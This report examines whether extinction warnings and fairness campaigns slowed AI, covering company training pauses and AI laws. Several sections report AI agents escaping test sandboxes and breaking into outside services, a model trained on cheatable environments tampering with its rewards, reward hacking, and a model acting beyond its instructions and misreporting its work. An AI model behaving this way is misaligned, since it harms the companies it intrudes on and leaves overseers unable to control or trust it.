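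The same people also created work that takes developers time. They funded research on alignment and pressed companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Tallinn said Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. Any estimate of how much the movement sped up AI has to subtract such delays.

But some safety research has made AI more useful, which complicates the subtraction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Legg and Amodei co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Being able to reason step by step about the likely results of its actions also makes a model more capable, and Legg told Patel in *Shane Legg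 (DeepMind Founder)* that a safe system would need to do this.

### Danger as advertising

A more cynical claim is that AI companies talk about danger because it sells. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be powerful, so customers and investors should want it. Landau-Taylor's argument concerns founders who believed the warnings, but the advertising claim doesn't depend on sincerity, since an honest warning can impress investors as much as a calculated one.

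There is very little evidence that warnings of doom drew money or talent into AI. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on Twitter: "Near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Less than three weeks later he complained that hype on Twitter was out of control, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that his post had come across as a strong hint about what OpenAI had achieved. Ominous talk from a chief executive can evidently attract reporters, but the episode is not evidence that anyone bought a subscription or invested because of it.

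Talk of catastrophe can also hurt a company by frightening customers and inviting regulation, and lawyers could quote it in court after an accident. Many of the warnings came from people with nothing to sell. Yudkowsky had no AI product in the 2000s, and Altman wrote his blog post months before OpenAI existed. Companies have raised money without such warnings, too. Mistral, a French developer whose chief executive has mocked talk of AGI as religious, raised €105 million in 2023 within weeks of its founding.

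Researchers could test the claim more directly by showing investors two descriptions of the same AI company, identical except that one includes a warning from its founder about human extinction, and asking how much they would invest. If the warning led investors to offer more, it would work as advertising, at least under those conditions. Showing that a company deliberately used such warnings as advertising would require internal messages in which staff recommended frightening language because it brought in customers or money.

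## Did extinction warnings make AI companies pause?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it might be dangerous. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, an early form of the charge that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. OpenAI had delayed the release but continued its research. It did not halt training over safety until the summer of 2026, as the newsletter mtslive pointed out in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, and by then its agents had broken into another company.

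### GPT-2

OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. The company was worried about fake news articles, impersonation and spam, not extinction.

OpenAI immediately published a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size. In May 2019 it switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, MIT Technology Review reported, and it published the whole model that November, almost nine months after the announcement. Before the full release, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and it had found no malicious use of the versions it had published. Frontier progress didn't slow. Nvidia described a language model more than five times as large in August 2019,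 and OpenAI announced GPT-3, over a hundred times as large, in May 2020.

The beliefs of OpenAI's staff explain the decision better than an incident or public pressure, since no accident had occurred and few people outside the field knew what a language model was. The company's 2018 charter predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and the GPT-2 announcement cited that prediction. Some of the founders had feared for humanity's survival, so extinction warnings may have contributed to a delay over concerns about spam. But computer security researchers also delay publishing flaws they discover, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

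OpenAI held back GPT-4 for about seven months to test its alignment, according to mtslive. That delay ended in March 2023, shortly before the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, so the request cannot have caused it.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

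No leading developer announced a pause in the six months after the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but these were weaker than GPT-4, so the proposed pause did not cover them. OpenAI came closest to pausing. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, so he was probably not following its advice.

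Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" for their refusal. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published by his Future of Life Institute, credits the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about AI risk. Such a conversation could affect companies years later, but the effect would be hard to trace.

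The heads of the three companies signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023, which committed them to no specific action. In July OpenAI created a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties extra safeguards to specified levels of model ability. Neither OpenAI's team nor Anthropic's policy stopped a training run at the time.

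In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Bengio, Wozniak, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released more capable models within two months.

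### What stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The tasks take place in automatically scored exercises called "environments". Fortune (2026) describes a weakness of the method called reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test. In pretraining, the earlier and broader stage, a model learns from huge amounts of data.

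| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Ended |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August |
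| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Withheld as of 18 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | No end date | Paused as of 30 November |

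### OpenAI's August pause

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which ones to restart. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued. In September OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

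OpenAI said it wanted to "take the time necessary" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It said it acted then because of the break-in and early test evidence that Astra, its next model, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. This is true of some extra monitoring that OpenAI required for Astra after the tests. But the first restrictions immediately followed the break-in, so it was clearly the main trigger.

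The test result is harder to separate from years of warnings. The result mattered because OpenAI had already written rules for models with that level of ability, which it first published in December 2023, about seven months after Altman signed the extinction statement. If fear of catastrophe led the company to write those rules, the warnings helped cause the 2026 pause. A company worried only about ordinary crime might also have tested its models for hacking ability, but it would have had less reason to delay a training run over the result.

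Altman later said that the pace of development had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI during those weeks, so staff opinion may also have contributed to the pause. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several safety leaders who had recently left the company. That makes it harder to credit the pause to safety staff, unless the departures worried those who remained. Public pressure was strong by August, though much of it came from the break-in.

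OpenAI reports that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Both claims come from the company, which had an interest in showing that it took the incident seriously.

### Anthropic's training environments

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A configuration error had left an outside organisation's test system connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude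 took unauthorized actions* (2026), it did so to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed systems in which models run.

The incidents had happened during testing, not training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed them on the models as well as the configuration, because the models had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If it had seen only a configuration problem, it could have disconnected the test systems and carried on. But it suspected that flawed training environments had made the models behave this way. To check, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

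This reason to pause makes sense only to someone who believes that small faults in training can produce dangerous motives. People who warn of extinction have argued this for years, so their ideas probably influenced how Anthropic interpreted the incidents, even though the incidents determined when it acted.

Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year supports this explanation. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which it avoids because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after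 repairs.

These steps came before the July incidents and the public reaction to them, so internal findings and employees' beliefs are the likely causes. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since a model that cheats is less useful to customers. The freeze was milder than a training pause because it stopped changes to the environments, but not necessarily the training itself.

In its report on the changes after the incidents, Axios described how Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic says that effort began in early April. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, so Anthropic gave up some capability research months before the summer's bad publicity.

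### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for companies to coordinate their pace of development. The letter appeared within weeks of the first pauses, so it is better evidence of what employees already believed than of a separate cause of the pauses. It also shows that a chief executive who slowed development would have support among the staff.

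On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

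Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research, but he did not want training to stop.

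Amodei wrote in the essay that a pause had "made little sense" at the time of the 2023 letter. Models could not yet act on their own in any coherent way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Faster progress and an actual break-in later persuaded him to slow down, but the best-known public warning had not, even though he had been worried about AI for years.

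The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed the industry should pace the development of the most advanced AI and promised to give evaluators access too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

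These executives gave up little by supporting the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Even the promise about evaluators was hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the access companies had granted but complained that it was less than an employee's, partly because the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets.

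Public concern had also risen just before the essay appeared. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream and helped Amodei get a good reception. The resignation came too late to explain the pauses in August.

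### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an experimental OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it should have had no internet connection. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It resumed after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

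This incident was minor compared with the July break-in, yet OpenAI responded with a very broad pause. The reason may have been technical. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own systems, and they found several unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. A second escape only two months after the first was also reason to doubt the repairs.

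OpenAI may also have paused because Altman had publicly agreed eight days earlier to pace frontier development, and carrying on as normal after another escape would have embarrassed him. Public pressure may therefore partly explain why the pause was so broad, and perhaps why OpenAI publicised it, but the incident explains when it happened.

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A different model had reached the chatbot on 20 September.

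An internal test result is enough to explain this decision. Customers would not want to give their files and passwords to a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay even if nobody feared extinction. But Jain said that training the model to be more persistent on difficult tasks risked making it more willing to act without permission. A company that cared only about performance might have accepted more of that risk, so employees' beliefs or recent criticism could have raised the standard that the model failed to meet.

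In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases. However, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon became available to the public, and Hong tried it, among other models, on Epoch AI's office tasks.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

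Anthropic's training delay is the most promising case for the influence of extinction warnings because the company says no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that he began working on AI's risks in 2016 and that careful developers can make those risks very small. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

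Anthropic was also under pressure from people who fear extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. This criticism can matter because Anthropic recruits from that community. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rival employers became more interested in such practices when candidates gave them that reason. If he is right, years of warnings can slow a company by changing what its best applicants demand.

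But the essay may not give the original motive for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found the delay mentioned in the document that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The company said in the filing that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Preventing theft protects the public from misuse, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

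The original start date was never public, so outsiders cannot verify the length of the delay. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic at the prospect of a six-week delay. But the rise is poor evidence that they liked it, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy shares.

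### What incidents leave for fear to explain

The timing suggests that warnings alone did not frighten companies into pausing. No leading developer announced a pause in the months after the 2023 letter or the 2025 statement, but two suspended some of their training within weeks of the break-ins in the summer of 2026.

Incidents alone may not be enough to cause a pause. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Meta's Muse model broke into another company during testing. If Google and Meta hardly changed their training schedules after these similar incidents, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic would look more like a result of their employees' beliefs. If all four companies stopped similar work for similar periods, the incidents would be enough to explain the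 pauses. Google spoke publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked questions, so it could also have paused without announcing it.

The effect of public fear is difficult to isolate because the same incidents increased it. KTVU reports that campaigners' longstanding calls for caution gained wider support after models began to circumvent instructions, so some of the pressure on companies in September came indirectly from the July break-in. Dated internal messages could show whether fear lengthened the pause. It did if managers kept training on hold because of the public mood after engineers said the repairs were complete. Fear added little if managers based the length of the pause on how long repairs would take.

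### How much time the frontier lost

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause delays progress at the frontier by the length of the pause or the paused company's lead, whichever is smaller, so this delay's effect depends on how far ahead Anthropic was.

No one has measured Anthropic's lead in November, but Epoch AI's scores give a plausible range. In 2025 and 2026, one OpenAI model led its competitors for a little over three months and another for just under seven weeks. If Anthropic's lead was similar to either, the six-week pause was shorter than the lead and delayed the frontier by the full six weeks. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that delay equals about 1.6 points, roughly half the margin of error on a leading model's score. If Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI, the pause didn't delay the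 frontier, because OpenAI could reach the next level on time.

Six weeks is probably too high an estimate of the slowdown, even if Anthropic was well ahead. The delay affects only the pretraining of a new model, and the company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. Its researchers can also prepare better methods while they wait, and the extra security work may prevent a longer interruption later.

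Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety work is not satisfactory by January. Given a seven-week lead, extending it to three months would still set the frontier back by only seven weeks.

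## Which laws came from each campaign, and do they slow AI?

A law can hold back every developer in its territory at once, so it could delay frontier AI by more than one company's lead over its rivals. Legislators have rarely used that power on AI, and none of the laws in the table requires anyone to stop training models. Laws that came from fairness campaigns mostly require organisations to check or explain the software they use to judge people, while those that came from fear of catastrophe mostly require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

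| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From fairness campaigns** | | | |
| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers that rely heavily on software to hire or promote | Yearly bias audit, published; notice to candidates | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Makers and users of AI for decisions on jobs, loans, health care and so on | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | Repealed before it took effect |
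| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Much the same groups, with more exemptions | Notices, explanations and human review | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (2024) | Makers and users of AI in hiring, credit, policing and other sensitive areas | Risk management, data checks, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| **From fear of catastrophe** | | | |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers of very large models | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
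| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plans, audits, a means of shutdown, liability | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
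| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties on the largest | Documentation; for the largest, risk tests, security and incident reports | In force since August 2025 |

### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 is the best place to look for a measured effect because it has been in force longest. An employer that uses covered software must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats each race and sex. The employer must publish the result and tell candidates about the software, but the law does not forbid using a biased tool.

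The law has mixed origins. It followed years of attempts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent. Several civil rights groups objected that the bill was too weak, while Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, supported it. A company that already audits its product can gain from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same program while only one has to audit it.

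Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered software. If a fifth did, the 18 audits would mean that 23% of those employers complied. If four-fifths did, the rate would be 6%.

Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8, the level below which discrimination is usually suspected. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to keep them private. *Null Compliance* puts the highest fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

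Later evidence is also discouraging for the law's supporters. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 audit reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York's state comptroller then examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the right department.

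Some employers may still have stopped using their hiring software. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), employment lawyer Michael Schulman said people had told him they had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. Some of his clients worried that this would leave them with less diverse applicants. A cautious legal department could plausibly drop a tool to avoid an audit, even with no enforcement. But this is one lawyer's account of unnamed employers, and others could avoid the audit and keep their software by saying that a person made the decision.

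A better test would compare the use of hiring software by New York employers and similar employers across the river in New Jersey, before and after July 2023. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the law reduced adoption slightly or not at all. The law had no obvious way to slow frontier AI, since most employers lease the software from specialised suppliers and the duties fall on the employers.

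### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado's AI Act would have required much more. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Users would also have had to assess each system's impact every year and set up a risk management policy, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

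Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said that legislators should make it less burdensome. They could not agree on how, and in 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the act until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains. The judge approved this agreement without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

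Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably hurried them, but the retreat had already begun. The replacement followed recommendations from a working group Polis had set up the previous autumn, and he had wanted a lighter law from the beginning.

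Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency Requirements* (2026), an organisation must tell people when software plays a material part in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can ask it to correct false data and have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 offenders usually get 60 days to fix the violation first. The agreement with xAI also covers the new law, so enforcement may begin later than January 2027.

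xAI claimed that the repealed act would affect a frontier model, because the company would have to redesign, retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to comply. If that were true, a fairness law could have taken researchers and chips away from frontier development. But xAI was trying to win a case, and no court tested the claim. The duty applied to systems that were a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, so xAI could perhaps have avoided it by barring customers from using Grok for such decisions. The replacement law exempts language systems that only provide information, and developers who don't know that a customer has built their product into a decision tool.

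Technology companies had warned that they might avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). Since the original act never took effect, nobody can check whether they would have done so. Some may have delayed a purchase while waiting to see what the law would require, but no one has measured this. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, conceded to CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" but said he had never wanted to hurt AI (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

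### Europe's two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft focused on high-risk uses such as hiring, lending, education and policing, and digital and civil rights groups pressed for stronger protections. Fairness campaigns deserve only part of the credit or blame, because discrimination was just one of those groups' concerns and the duties for high-risk uses also cover physical safety in products such as medical devices.

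Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. Companies complained that technical standards were not ready, and an amending law that took effect in July postponed the duties for sensitive uses to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Until they take effect, the duties can slow AI only by making companies hesitate or prepare early.

The first draft of the EU's AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter, lobbied to add them. The European Parliament took up the idea after ChatGPT's release, but France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules late in the negotiations, partly to protect start-ups such as Mistral. Under the final act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must also test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report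 serious incidents. Copyright holders and businesses that build on other companies' models also wanted information from developers, so fear of catastrophe was not the only reason for this part of the act.

European officials can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, far more than any American law in the table allows. But officials gained this power only in August 2026, so there has been little time to observe an effect. Before then, the best-known delays to AI products in Europe mostly arose from privacy or competition law.

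### From Biden's order to SB 53

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had used that many calculations at the time. Politico reported that year that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped to write these provisions and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded OpenAI. The order also had a long section on discrimination and civil rights, so both campaigns could claim parts of it.

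Reporting requirements do not stop developers from training AI models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules under President Biden's AI executive order in September 2024 but had not made them final by the time he left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back, which relieved developers of a modest amount of paperwork.

California's SB 1047 came closer to slowing development. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The state could have sued a company whose failure to take precautions led to such harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended version's benefits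 probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for sensitive decisions. Fairness laws focus on those uses, and a law written that way would not restrict most frontier training.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

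Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and some of the bill's sponsors came from outside the movement that fears extinction. One sponsor, Encode, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California proposal to use algorithms in bail decisions, because the students considered the algorithms racially biased. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power. The extinction and fairness campaigns can evidently share staff and allies, which makes it harder to credit a law to either one.

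New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, but developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure.

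SB 53, a California law, might slow developers by making their own promises enforceable. The law already required OpenAI to follow its published framework when the company announced its pause in August 2026, though OpenAI has not named the law as a reason for the pause. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

An early dispute suggests SB 53 has had little effect on releases. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its framework. OpenAI denied this and kept the model available. Epoch AI's measurements also show no obvious change in the pace of frontier progress after the law took effect in January, although they could miss a delay of several weeks.

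This evidence fits poorly with the prediction that talk of extinction would lead to laws that cripple AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand that governments shut down all large training runs and lower the legal limit on computing power every year. More than two years after their paper, legislators in California and New York have instead required companies to document how they are addressing the danger. The warnings may still have made these laws possible. But a developer that already tests its models and publishes a safety policy has little more to do to comply, and the largest developers did both before SB 53.

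### What the cost estimates assume

The best-known estimates of what AI laws cost come from organisations that oppose them. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It based this on a study for the European Commission, which estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to spending on an AI system.

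Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the think tank had misused it. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only if their makers had none of the required precautions in place already. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If these cost as much as other systems on average, compliance would add

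0.17 × 0.05 = 0.9% to 0.17 × 0.15 = 2.6%

to total spending on AI, and less if some companies already took the precautions. This is a forecast too, and it leaves out the cost of uncertainty, since a company may abandon a product because it cannot tell which category it belongs to. Even so, the difference between 20% and 2.6% comes almost entirely from what each side assumed about the number of systems the law covers.

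A newer American estimate has a similar weakness. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on assuming that state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

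The association also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 became law. Working out which of these laws apply can be expensive for a company that operates in every state, even if each law is mild. The association's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate in December 2026 that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a good argument that small companies would suffer most, since they cannot spread the legal costs over many customers. Frontier developers can spread those costs, so the burden should affect adoption more than frontier progress.

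Colorado's legislative staff expected the state to need $46,190 and two-fifths of one employee's time for the new law in its first financial year, according to McLeer (2026) in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*. The estimate doesn't include what companies will spend, but a state that plans to spend so little is unlikely to investigate many of them.

No independent study has isolated the effect of any of these laws on AI investment or release dates. Europe attracts much less private AI investment than the United States, but it already did before the Commission proposed the AI Act. To show that SB 53 delayed releases, a researcher would need dated internal records of when each model was ready and why its release was delayed. Counting the weeks between releases would not separate legal delays from technical ones.

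### The attack on "woke AI"

Federal opposition to fairness laws is easy to trace because officials said what they opposed. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem, the order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Google's Gemini. The order affects what companies can sell to the government, and if it slows them at all, it is by giving them another standard to meet.

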